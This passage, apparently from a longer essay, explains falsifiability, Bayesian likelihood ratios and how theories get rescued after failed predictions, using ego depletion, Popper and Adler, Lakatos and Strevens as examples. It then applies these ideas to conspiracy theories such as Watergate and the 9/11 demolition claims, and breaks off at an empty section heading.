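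If journals accept only successes, every published result will be a success whether or not the effect exists, so each one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

In 2010, Hagger and his colleagues calculated that 50,445 unpublished experiments with an average effect of zero would be needed to cancel the published ones, and concluded that publication bias could not explain the result. But if the true effect is zero and researchers publish mostly the positive results, the unpublished results will be negative on average, and far fewer of them would be needed.

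Unpublished failures alone are unlikely to explain the 151 successes. If there were no effect, chance would produce a significant result in the predicted direction in about 2.5% of tests, so researchers would have needed some 6,000 tests to get that many. They would have needed fewer if they analyzed their data flexibly, for example by measuring several outcomes and reporting the one that worked, or by testing more people until the result became significant. If such choices let them find a success 30% of the time, about 500 tests would have been enough. Carter and McCullough cite a survey-based estimate that 78% of psychologists had failed to report all their measures. They also cite a simulation with a true effect of zero, in which publication bias alone produced an apparent effect of 0.35 and flexible analysis raised it to 0.48.

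### Weak predictions

Meehl spent much of his later career pointing out another problem, which publishing every study would not remove. In psychology, nearly everything correlates at least slightly with everything else. In 1966 he and David Lykken examined 15 characteristics of 57,000 Minnesota high-school students, such as family background, leisure activities and plans. All 105 pairs of characteristics were related to a statistically significant degree, mostly for reasons that no theory had predicted.

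Many psychological theories predict only the direction of a relation, for example that anxious students will get lower marks. If almost every pair of traits is related, a worthless theory will get the direction right about half the time in a large enough sample. Even if a true theory always gets it right, a correct prediction then gives a likelihood ratio of only 2. Correctly predicting a correlation between 0.45 and 0.50 would give a much higher ratio, as Mendeleev's prediction of gallium's density did.

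Meehl noticed that better research therefore makes predictions harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology. Physicists often predict a number, and a more precise measurement gives the prediction more chances to fail. When psychologists predict only that two groups will differ, testing more people makes success easier and the test less severe, because a large sample can detect even a trivial difference.

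Baumeister's theory predicted that people would do worse on a second task after using self-control on a first, but not how much worse. An effect of either 0.08 or 0.62 would confirm it. Because experimenters assign people to groups at random, the correlations Meehl found among students' characteristics cannot explain a difference between the groups. But a demanding first task may also leave people bored or annoyed, which could make them do slightly worse on the second.

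### Does the trait have to exist?

In 2004 the Dutch psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden objected to defining a test's validity by a network of predictions. They argued that a test is valid if the trait it is meant to measure exists and differences in that trait cause differences in the scores. They treated whether researchers have good evidence of this as a separate question.

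Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size predicts vocabulary, reading and arithmetic because all four increase with age. It would therefore pass many predictive checks as a test of vocabulary, but it does not measure vocabulary, because vocabulary has no effect on shoe size.

Borsboom and his colleagues' account also deals better with mistaken theories. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by the laws in which it occurs. Many chemists in 1790 included caloric in their laws of heat, so on this view it is unclear what their thermometers measured. Borsboom and his colleagues can say that the thermometers measured temperature, because temperature existed and made the mercury rise.

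Researchers can't observe a hidden trait directly, so they still have to rely on predictions to find out whether it exists. They can learn from the objection that the most useful predictions are about what happens when something changes the trait. Cronbach and Meehl had themselves recommended experiments that test such predictions. If coaching raises children's scores on an ability test and also improves their schoolwork, the test may well measure ability. If only the scores improve, the children have probably learned how to take the test.

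Even a large and reliable ego depletion effect would therefore not have shown that a resource was running out. In the 2010 analysis, depleted people did better when researchers offered them incentives, which is odd if they had little self-control left. Defenders of the theory answer that people save some of the resource and use it when the reward is high enough. That is possible, but if people can always find more of the resource when offered a reward, it is hard to distinguish from motivation.

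## Why an explanation that fits every observation gains no support

Defenders of ego depletion can explain why people give up on a second task, and also why they carry on when someone offers them a reward. As a student in Vienna in 1919, the philosopher Karl Popper came to see the ability to explain opposite results as a weakness in a theory, though it may seem like a strength.

In the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority drive much of what people do. Adler explained the case easily, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold.

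Popper then imagined two men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Followers of Sigmund Freud could just as easily say that the first had repressed a desire and that the second had turned his into something noble. As far as Popper could tell, either theory could explain any behaviour.

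Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight that passes close to it, so that a star at the edge of the sun should appear about 1.75 arcseconds out of place (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newton's theory gives a shift of about 0.87 arcseconds if gravity attracts light as it attracts matter, and no shift if gravity does not affect light. Two British expeditions photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919. Their two main sets of photographs gave about 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, much closer to Einstein's figure than to either alternative.

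Einstein's theory could have failed this test, and most people before Einstein would have expected it to fail. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction of this kind. He proposed that a theory is scientific only if it conflicts with some possible observation, a property he called falsifiability.

Popper did not mean falsifiability as a test of truth. Few of his friends believed Einstein's theory in 1919, and he thought Freud and Adler had noticed important things. He also thought nearly all scientific theories began as myths and became testable later.

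### Did psychoanalysis make refutable claims?

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed with Popper's statement, quoted in *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation*, that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers". His favourite counterexample was Freud's claim that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia. Researchers could test this claim by checking whether paranoia becomes less common in a society that stops condemning homosexuality, since people there would have less reason to repress it.

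Adler also made refutable claims. For example, he held that birth order shapes a child's character, but large studies have since found little sign of this.

Grünbaum, himself a critic of Freud, wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Freud's theory of dreams was "false at its core", which it could hardly be if nothing could count against it. In an interview with the website Simply Charly, he complained that Popper's criterion lets in too much, since "the moon is made of green cheese" is falsifiable. Popper could accept this, because he meant the criterion to separate science from non-science, not to separate good theories from silly ones.

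The psychologist Louis Sass (1998) accepts that Grünbaum's example, Freud's claim about paranoia, may yield refutable predictions. But he thinks the example is untypical, because many of Freud's other claims clearly do not yield any. If he is right, whether psychoanalysis is falsifiable depends on which of its claims we are asking about.

If the predicted decline in paranoia did not occur, a Freudian could say that people still repressed their desires without knowing it. Popper wanted analysts to agree beforehand on what a patient could do that would refute psychoanalysis itself, not just one analyst's diagnosis. He doubted that analysts had ever discussed such criteria.

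### Probabilities have to add up to one

Probability shows most clearly why Adler's thousand cases gave his theory so little support, although Popper himself did not believe that evidence could make a theory probable. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. The probabilities a theory assigns to them must add up to one, so it can assign a higher probability to one outcome only by assigning lower probabilities to others.

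| Outcome | Probability on a sharp theory | Probability on an all-absorbing theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.25 | 3.4 to 1 for the sharp theory |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 to 1 for the all-absorbing theory |
| C | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 to 1 for the all-absorbing theory |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 to 1 for the all-absorbing theory |

Someone who initially thinks the two theories are equally probable should give the sharp one a probability of about 77% if A occurs and about 17% if anything else does. The all-absorbing theory can therefore gain support only when its rival fails, because it does not make any outcome more probable than the others.

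Even when an explanation that fits every observation gains on a sharper theory, its claim about causes gets no support. For example, one explanation might be that feelings of inferiority produce all four kinds of behaviour, and a rival might be that all four are equally probable for unknown reasons. Both give each outcome a probability of 0.25, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 whatever happens. Outcome B would therefore count against the sharp theory, but it would not be evidence that people feel inferior.

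A follower of Adler can't raise the 0.25 by pointing out that the drowning was almost certain once we know the man felt a need to prove he could commit a crime. The follower chose this version of the theory after hearing about the drowning, and would have chosen another after hearing about a rescue. If he has four versions, each making a different outcome certain, and no reason beforehand to prefer any of them, each version gets a quarter of the theory's probability. The theory as a whole then gives each outcome 0.25. Ptolemy's theory of the planets had the same problem.

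The sharp theory does not strictly rule out any of the four outcomes, so none of them could logically refute it. Many good scientific theories are like this. Mendel's laws predict that a quarter of the offspring of certain hybrid peas will be green. Getting 90 green peas out of 100 is logically compatible with the laws, but so improbable under them that nobody would go on applying them to those peas. A theory needs to make some outcomes much less probable than its rivals do.

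Repeating the experiment makes the difference in support between the theories much larger. If the sharp theory is true, 20 trials might produce A 17 times and the other outcomes three times. The combined likelihood ratio is then 3.4¹⁷ / 5³, or about 9 million to 1 in its favour. If all four outcomes are equally probable, A might occur only five times, and the evidence would favour the all-absorbing theory by about 67 million to 1. A theory that assigns 0.25 to each outcome is therefore testable in the long run. Its defenders can protect it from every possible result only by refusing to state any probabilities, so that they can also explain 17 As in 20 trials.

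### Conservation of expected evidence

If an observation would raise the probability of a hypothesis, then failing to make that observation must lower it. To see why, write H for the hypothesis and E for the observation. H may be true along with E or without it, so

**P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)**

P(E) and P(not-E) add up to one, so the present probability of H is a weighted average of the two values it could have after the observation. So if one of those values is higher than the present one, the other must be lower.

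For the doctors with the proposed diagnosis, finding the kidney damage would raise their probability that the disease was real from 20% to 50%, and not finding it would lower it to about 5.9%. The chance of finding it was 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so their average probability after looking would be 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%, the same as before. People who are almost sure they will see a confirmation, as the doctors were when they predicted only that some patients would feel worse, can gain very little support from it.

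Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in an essay of that title. A reference page of the same title on LessWrong, the online forum where the essay appears, gives the rule's older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Under this rule, a researcher can still be certain that an experiment will change her mind a great deal, as long as she cannot tell in which direction.

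Witch trials repeatedly counted opposite observations as evidence of guilt, so neither observation could support the charge. Friedrich Spee, a priest who had heard the confessions of condemned women, described the courts' reasoning in 1631. They took a bad life as evidence that the accused was guilty, but also a good life, because they believed witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Running away also counted against her, as did staying, which the courts attributed to the devil.

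Suppose a judge thinks a woman is 30% likely to be a witch, and would raise this to 40% whether or not she seemed afraid. His estimate should then already be 40% before he looks at her. Her seeming afraid gives him a reason to change his estimate only if he thinks witches and innocent women differ in how often they seem afraid.

Opposite observations can support the same hypothesis if another fact differs between the two cases. Global warming should make Europe warmer, unless it disrupts the ocean currents that bring heat from the tropics, in which case parts of Europe could get colder. A colder Europe with weaker currents might be evidence for the hypothesis, and so might a warmer Europe with normal currents. But a colder Europe with normal currents would count against it. The explanation is legitimate because scientists can measure the currents separately and say in advance which combinations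 they expect.

The absence of evidence counts for more when people would have been likely to find the evidence if it existed. If a gardener looks round a small lawn and sees no elephant, there is no elephant, but there may well be ants she hasn't seen. The same rule applies to believers in a conspiracy who treat missing documents as a sign of a cover-up, so they must accept that finding the documents would have counted against a cover-up.

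### When a prediction fails, what is to blame?

The 1919 eclipse results were less clear-cut than they appear in Popper's account. A second telescope in Brazil gave a shift of about 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian figure. The astronomers gave its photographs little weight because the sun's heat seemed to have put the instrument out of focus. In 1979, researchers remeasured the same photographs with modern equipment and got about 1.55 arcseconds.

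To predict what the plates would show, the astronomers needed both Einstein's theory and auxiliary assumptions, such as that the telescope had stayed in focus. When the prediction failed, they could conclude only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions was false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made the general point some years earlier, writing that the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*).

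Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic, so philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem. It threatens Popper's criterion because people can keep almost any theory after almost any result if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Popper knew that such rescues are always possible, but he said that they save a theory only by lowering its scientific status.

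Some rescues of a theory have succeeded, however. After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that it did not move quite as Newton's theory implied. In 1845 and 1846 Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. Each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain Uranus's motion. In September 1846 astronomers in Berlin looked where Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune within a degree of that position.

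Le Verrier then tried the same thing with the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. In 1859 he suggested that an unseen body or group of bodies near the sun caused it. People called the supposed planet Vulcan, and several observers reported seeing it, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting. Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced it existed. In 1915 Einstein explained the shift with his new theory of gravity, without an extra planet.

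| | Neptune | Vulcan |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction | Orbit of Uranus | Orbit of Mercury |
| Theory kept | Newton's | Newton's |
| Assumption changed | Number of planets | Number of planets |
| Independent check | Telescope | Telescope |
| Result | Planet found | No planet |
| What was wrong | The assumption | The theory |

Before anyone looked, nothing in Le Verrier's reasoning showed that Neptune would rescue Newton's theory and Vulcan would not. If anything, he had more reason to trust the theory when he proposed Vulcan in 1859, because it had already led him to Neptune. Both proposals were testable, since they implied that astronomers should be able to see something new. It would therefore be unfair to call Vulcan unscientific just because it was wrong.

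A change that seems designed only to make a theory fit the evidence may still have testable consequences that its critics have not noticed. After Michelson and Morley's experiment found no sign of the ether, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by exactly the amount needed to hide their motion. According to Gershman, Popper complained that this merely restored agreement between theory and experiment. But the proposal could be tested, because shrinking alone should not have hidden the motion in an instrument with arms of different lengths. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike used such an instrument in 1932 and still found no sign of the ether.

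### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to separate good rescues from bad ones by looking at a series of them. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk, Lakatos (1973) points out that scientists do not give up a theory merely because some facts contradict it. When Newton published his theory of gravity, people already knew that it did not properly account for the moon's motion. Lakatos thought that if Popper had asked Newton's followers what would make them abandon the theory, some would have had as much trouble answering as a Marxist.

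Lakatos therefore judged research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core of central claims, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity, which its supporters decide not to give up. It also has a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) separates two conditions that a progressive programme must meet. Changes to the programme must lead to new predictions, and some of these must come true. The change that introduced Neptune met both conditions, but the one that introduced Vulcan met only the first, because its new prediction failed. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only ever explain facts that already counted against it, or if their new predictions keep failing.

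One of Lakatos's favourite examples of progress was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. Halley expected it around the end of 1758, and an amateur astronomer saw it that Christmas. Lakatos exaggerated when he said Halley had calculated its return to the minute. Shortly before the sighting, three French astronomers worked out that Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet, and their date for its closest approach to the sun was still about a month off. But no rival theory of comets could have come nearly so close.

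His main example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country, and that socialist countries would not come into conflict with one another. When these predictions failed, they explained each failure afterwards, for example with a theory of how imperialism had raised workers' living standards. Popper similarly thought that Marxism had made testable predictions that failed, and that its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence. He thought psychoanalysis, unlike Marxism, had been untestable from the start.

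Lakatos had been a communist official in Hungary before he turned against Marxism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science. The fact that his criterion excludes it is therefore weak evidence that the criterion works, though his motive does not make the criterion wrong.

Later evidence undercut its verdict on intelligence research. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by his colleague Lakatos, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating, while the rival programme based on heredity was not. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next in many countries. Heredity could not explain this, because the higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones. Flynn's finding showed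 that environments can produce large differences between groups, and it put the environmental programme ahead of its rival, though it did not settle what causes every such difference.

Lakatos had allowed for such comebacks. He said his method did not offer "instant rationality", that a new programme might need decades to get going, and that it was not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one as long as its supporters kept its record public. Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, objected that standards like these have no force without a time limit, and that any limit would be arbitrary, because if it is reasonable to wait ten years for a programme to recover, it is also reasonable to wait eleven. Mayo (1996) points out in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* that Lakatos also conceded that people can defend any hard core "progressively". A clever enough supporter might always find some new prediction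 to add.

### Glorious and desperate rescues

Bayes' theorem offers a way to divide the blame for a failure. The philosopher Michael Strevens worked out in 2001 how this should go when a failed prediction shows only that a theory and an auxiliary assumption are not both true. Call the theory h and the auxiliary assumption a. If the theory is true, the prediction can fail only because the auxiliary assumption is false, which has a probability of 1 − P(a given h). Strevens's simplest case treats the failure as certain if the theory is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − P(a given h), and the new probability of the theory is

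**P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))**

Suppose astronomers are 90% sure of Newton's theory and 50% sure of the assumption that they know of all the planets that matter, and that neither belief depends on the other. The probability that both are true is 0.45, that only the theory is true 0.45, that only the assumption is true 0.05, and that both are false 0.05. The failed prediction rules out the first case, and the remaining three add up to 0.55. The theory now has a probability of 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%, and the assumption 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If the astronomers had started out 50% sure of the theory and 90% sure of the assumption, the theory would now be at 9% and the assumption at 82%.

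| Kind of rescue | Theory before | Theory after | Assumption before | Assumption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glorious | 90% | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| Desperate | 50% | 9% | 90% | 82% |

Strevens calls a rescue glorious when the theory is strong enough for most of the blame to fall on the assumption. In a desperate rescue, people try to blame an assumption that was more credible than the theory. The astronomers in the first case should think it 91% likely that they have missed a planet, so they have good reason to look for it. Those in the second case should think it only 18% likely.

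By this measure, Le Verrier's search for Vulcan looked like a "glorious" rescue of Newton's theory in 1859, because the theory then had an excellent record. A glorious rescue is reasonable on the evidence available at the time, but it can still fail.

Gershman uses this analysis to argue that people who keep a belief after a failed prediction are not always biased, because someone with good reason to be confident in a theory should mostly blame an auxiliary assumption instead. But the calculation assumes that whatever people replace that assumption with fits the observation almost perfectly. Gershman thinks people tend to reason this way. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. Gershman accepts that the same habit can lead to preposterous beliefs.

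The larger difficulty is that the result depends on the prior probabilities. An astronomer who was 90% sure of Newton's theory and one who was 50% sure could both reason correctly about the same failure and blame different things. Laudan (1997) calls the Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem "no solution at all" and thinks scientists mainly care about something other than how probable their theories are. His verdict seems too harsh, since the calculation shows what someone has to believe to blame the assumption, and others can then ask whether those beliefs were reasonable before the failure.

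It also shows that each rescue makes the theory less probable. In the astronomers' case, each failure halves the theory's odds. If they had to rescue it repeatedly, each time by giving up a separate assumption that had seemed 50% likely, its probability would fall from 90% to 82%, then to 69%, 53% and 36%. Someone who began 99.9% sure of the theory would need ten such failures to fall below 50%.

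This still does not settle when to give up on a theory, because an improbable theory can be worth working on. A physicist might reasonably spend years on an idea she thinks has a 10% chance of being right, if it would matter enough and few others were working on it. Lakatos was mostly concerned with which programmes people may work on, while Strevens's calculation is about what they should believe. On the question of belief, someone can answer Feyerabend by saying that confidence in a theory should fall with every excuse made for it, even if there is no date on which work has to stop.

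### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

People call a claim unfalsifiable for three different reasons, and the reasons call for different responses.

| Sense | Meaning | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In principle | No possible observation would count against the claim | The world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories | Only a change in the claim |
| In practice for now | An observation could count against it, but nobody can make it yet | Before 1959, any detailed claim about the far side of the moon | Better instruments, or time |
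| Through its holders' conduct | Observations do count against it, but its supporters explain them all away | Marxism, as Popper and Lakatos described it | A change in how supporters treat evidence |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the hard core of a research programme may be unfalsifiable both because scientists are reluctant to give it up and because it has no observable consequences on its own. Newton's laws, for example, imply nothing about tonight's sky without the masses and positions of the planets. The laws are still falsifiable in principle, because together with those figures they imply a great deal, and astronomers can often check the figures separately.

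Someone defending a claim can also move from one sense of "unfalsifiable" to another. "The workers will become poorer" is easy to test, but a Marxist who answers every rise in wages with a new excuse makes it unfalsifiable through his conduct. If he then says that the workers are poorer in a way no measurement could show, he has replaced it with a claim that is unfalsifiable in principle. Critics who call claims of catastrophic AI risk unfalsifiable may be using the word in any of the three senses.

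Being untestable does not show that a claim is false. If no observation could bear on a claim, every observation is equally likely whether the claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the claim's probability does not change. Untestable claims also cannot all be false. No observation could refute the claim that the world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, and none could refute its denial, but one of the two must be true.

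Even more clearly, a claim can be true when people merely lack the means to test it. The number of raindrops that fell on Rome in the year Caesar died was either odd or even, though nobody will ever find out which. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars are made of, but within thirty years astronomers were identifying elements in the stars from their light.

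How a claim's supporters behave is not evidence about whether the claim is true. An astronomer who refused to look at any evidence would still be right that the earth goes round the sun. But others can't learn much from his confidence, because he would be just as confident if he were wrong. An outsider should therefore set his testimony aside and look at the evidence directly.

An untested claim has less support than one that has passed a test. It has only its prior probability, which is often low for a detailed story because many other stories would fit the same facts. Adler may have been right that the man who drowned the child felt inferior. But he would have said the same of the man who tried to save the child, so neither man's behaviour was evidence that he felt inferior.

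## Conspiracy theories and evidence of a cover-up

In June 1972 police caught five men burgling the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. President Nixon said in August that his lawyer, John Dean, had investigated and found that nobody then working at the White House was involved. In September a grand jury charged the burglars and two men who had directed them, and the Justice Department said it had no evidence against anyone else. Anyone who still suspected Nixon's senior staff had to explain away both results, but the suspicion was correct. Dean later testified that he had never carried out that investigation, and in August 1974 Nixon resigned, days after releasing a tape of himself approving a plan to obstruct the FBI.

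Unlike Adler, someone who investigates a conspiracy has reason to think that the people they study are planting evidence to mislead them. Conspirators destroy documents and lay false trails, so a theory about them should lead us to expect that some evidence will be missing and some will be false. Keeley (1999) argued in *Of Conspiracy Theories* that people who strictly followed the rule of dropping a theory when evidence contradicts it would have dropped the theory of a Watergate conspiracy too early. They would have made the same mistake about the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, in which American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and sent some of the money to Nicaraguan rebels.

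The same reasoning can protect a false theory indefinitely. Keeley knew of no theories other than conspiracy theories whose believers treat evidence against them as evidence for them. The more evidence officials produce for their account, the more determined they seem to believers to deceive everyone. Keeley concluded in *Of conspiracy theories* that people cannot tell good conspiracy theories from bad ones before looking at the evidence. He thought they could only follow how a theory fares over time, and give it up when it requires them to distrust more people and institutions than they can accept.

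### What a clean inquiry is worth

Suppose the odds that a conspiracy lies behind some event are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. Investigators search thoroughly and find nothing. The probability of finding nothing is 0.50 if there is a well-hidden conspiracy. If there is none, it is 0.98 rather than 1, because investigators occasionally mistake innocent confusion for a plot. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.98, or about 0.51, so the odds fall to about 1 to 194.

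Finding nothing was almost twice as probable without a conspiracy as with one, even though the inquiry might well have missed a real conspiracy. If the inquiry had found evidence of a plot, the ratio would have been 0.50 / 0.02 = 25, and the probability of a conspiracy would have risen from 1% to about 20%. Anyone who would have taken that result as support for the theory has to accept that finding nothing counts against it.

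Three independent clean inquiries each multiply the odds by 0.51, which lowers them to about 1 to 745. But if the second and third inquiries mostly reread the files of the first, they add little, because whatever fooled the first would probably fool them too. Dean's supposed investigation provided almost no evidence. The White House would have announced that its staff were innocent whether or not they were, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

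The figure of 0.50 matters most, and believers and sceptics often disagree about it. In *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, Boudry (2022) argues that the figure should usually be low for a large plot. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's observation that an event usually leaves many more traces than anyone would need to establish that it happened. A burglar who wipes off his fingerprints still leaves footprints, and has to remove each trace separately. Conspirators also have to meet, send messages and trust one another to keep quiet.

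Boudry's main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Al-Qaeda tried to keep its plans secret, but the CIA and FBI could have worked out the plot if they had shared the information they already had. By the evening of the attacks, the CIA's director could tell the president who was responsible. Some people believe that American officials had the Twin Towers demolished with explosives. Dozens or hundreds of people would have needed weeks to prepare this in busy office buildings. Thousands of people have looked for evidence of it, but no document or confession has turned up.

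One objection is that we know only about the conspiracies that came to light. If many others succeeded, the known ones give a misleading picture of how hard it is to keep a secret. Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, replies that the known cases at least show how conspirators give themselves away, so anyone who cites them as a reason to suspect a hidden plot is also citing evidence that such plots come out. His reply doesn't remove the bias, since the undiscovered cases may be different. But the objection is much stronger for small plots than for large ones. Boudry accepts that a handful of people could have planned the assassination of President Kennedy, whereas preparing two skyscrapers for demolition would be hard to hide, however many other secrets people have kept.

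The CIA's MK-Ultra programme is evidence for both sides. It began in 1953 and included giving people LSD without their knowledge. In 1973 the agency's director ordered the programme's files destroyed, but about 20,000 pages survived because someone had stored them with financial records, and the CIA found them in 1977. The cover-up failed, as Boudry's argument would suggest, but the public did not learn of the programme for about twenty years.

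### The cost of a bigger plot

When an inquiry finds no evidence of a conspiracy, a believer can say that the investigators were part of it. Boudry thinks this leads to a regress. A plot that includes the investigators is larger, so it should leave more traces, and if nobody finds those either, the believer has to enlarge the plot again. For example, someone who believes that a small group ordered Kennedy's assassination has to explain why the Warren Commission, the official inquiry, concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone. If they say the Commission was part of the plot, they also have to explain why nobody has exposed the Commission.

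Suppose a larger plot, in which the conspirators control all three inquiries, is 50 times less probable at the start than the small one. Its prior odds are then 1 to 4,950. If the larger plot exists, every inquiry is certain to find nothing, so each clean result slightly raises its odds.

| Clean inquiries so far | Odds of the small plot | Odds of the larger plot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 4,950 |
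| 1 | 1 to 194 | 1 to 4,851 |
| 2 | 1 to 380 | 1 to 4,754 |
| 3 | 1 to 745 | 1 to 4,659 |

The three inquiries are not evidence against the larger plot, but it was so improbable to begin with that it is still much less probable than the small one. Counting both versions, the odds of a conspiracy are about 1 to 643. To protect the theory from the evidence, the believer has had to adopt a version with a much lower prior.

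This move is sometimes reasonable. The small plot has a 1 in 8 chance of escaping three honest inquiries (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the larger plot ends up more probable if it was more than an eighth as probable as the small one at the start. That could easily be true in a dictatorship where the suspects appoint the investigators. Boudry similarly says that a lack of evidence is more informative in an open society, where journalists can investigate and witnesses have less to fear. In 1972 it was also reasonable to suspect that a White House investigation of itself was not honest.

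### When believers blame the inquiry

Two people can also read the same report, reason correctly and end up disagreeing more. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, apply Strevens's analysis of failed predictions to conspiracy theories. Here the prediction fails when an inquiry finds no conspiracy, and the auxiliary assumption is that the inquiry was honest and competent.

A reader who is 90% sure of the conspiracy and 50% sure that the inquiry is sound is in the same position as the astronomers who trusted Newton's theory and looked for a new planet. If the inquiry finds no conspiracy, he should still be 82% sure there was one, and should conclude that the investigators are probably dishonest or incompetent. Another reader, who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance of a conspiracy and is 90% sure that the inquiry is sound, should lower that chance to about 0.1% and hardly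 change her trust in the inquiry.

Poth and Dolega therefore doubt that conspiracy theorists are irrational in how they respond to counter-evidence. On this analysis, critics should ask whether the believer had good reason to be 90% sure in the first place, and how many such rescues the theory has needed.

Critics often add that believers accept conspiracy theories that contradict one another. Poth and Dolega question whether this shows incoherence either. Someone might give the official account of a death a probability of 90%, and murder by the secret service and murder by a business rival 5% each. If she learns that officials lied about the case, she might reasonably revise these to 60%, 20% and 20%. Both murder theories now seem more likely to her, although they cannot both be true. She would be incoherent if her probabilities for the three accounts added up to more than 100%, as they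 would if she thought each murder theory more likely than not.

What Strevens calls glorious and desperate rescues differ in degree, and a rescue that looks desperate at the time may later turn out to be right. Poth and Dolega count Watergate as a glorious rescue, but they do not settle the case of people who believe that the CIA was involved in the spread of crack cocaine in American cities.

### Is the fault in the theory or the believer?

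In 2002 the philosopher Steve Clarke argued that many conspiracy theories are what Lakatos called degenerating research programmes, because their supporters keep changing other assumptions to protect the central claim and do not make successful new predictions. Clarke thought it rational to believe in the Watergate conspiracy, in which suspicion led reporters to new facts, such as a $25,000 cheque for Nixon's re-election campaign that had ended up in a burglar's bank account. He later complained that supporters of the demolition theory had not worked it out in enough detail to test, and relied on pointing out gaps in the official account.

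Lee Basham, a philosopher who defends conspiracy theories as a class, objected that Clarke gives no usable standard for judging when a research programme has degenerated. Feyerabend had made the same complaint about Lakatos. Clarke has since argued that the problem lies in how people treat a theory, because supporters can make any theory self-sealing.

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, defines a conspiracy theory as a way of holding a belief in which the believer uses the supposed conspiracy to dismiss any counter-evidence that could turn up in normal circumstances. Someone might believe that acupuncture cures most diseases and that drug companies are hiding this. If he would begin to doubt it when acupuncture failed to cure his flu, he believes in a conspiracy but does not hold a conspiracy theory in Napolitano's sense.

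She argues that nobody can rationally hold a belief in this self-insulated way. New evidence leaves a rational person's confidence unchanged only if that person is already certain or if the evidence is equally probable whether or not the belief is true. Nobody can reasonably be certain about a secret plot, and all possible evidence can be equally probable either way only if the theory is extremely vague. "Somebody was behind 9/11 and is hiding the truth" is compatible with any evidence, but it explains very little. A more specific theory, such as "Officials planted explosives in the steel beams of the Twin Towers", explains why the towers fell but also implies that investigators should have found a good deal of residue.

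Napolitano accepts that conspirators who read a theory about themselves could plant different false evidence to make its predictions fail, but they cannot change how they carried out a past event. If they could interfere with every prediction, she says, we should suspend judgement, not believe the theory.

She also considers people who distrust the sources of counter-evidence. Suppose Anna believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are covering this up. If she already had good reasons to distrust doctors and journalists, she might reasonably ignore what they say. But it would be irrational for her to treat their disagreement alone as proof that they are part of the cover-up.

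Napolitano's definition has some odd results. The same theory can be a conspiracy theory when one person believes it and not when another does. If a follower of QAnon, the theory that Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of child abusers, gives it up after two years because of the evidence against it, he never held a conspiracy theory. Napolitano answers that she is proposing a useful term for researchers, which does not have to match everyday speech exactly.

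Quassim Cassam focuses more on why people spread and accept conspiracy theories. Harris (2022) reports in *Conspiracy Theories, Populism, and Epistemic Autonomy* that Cassam regards them as a form of political propaganda and has also attributed belief in them to gullibility. Either may be true of many cases, but people can also spread a true claim for political reasons or believe one out of gullibility. Cassam's account is therefore better at explaining why a theory is popular than at showing whether it is false.

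### Three senses of "self-sealing"

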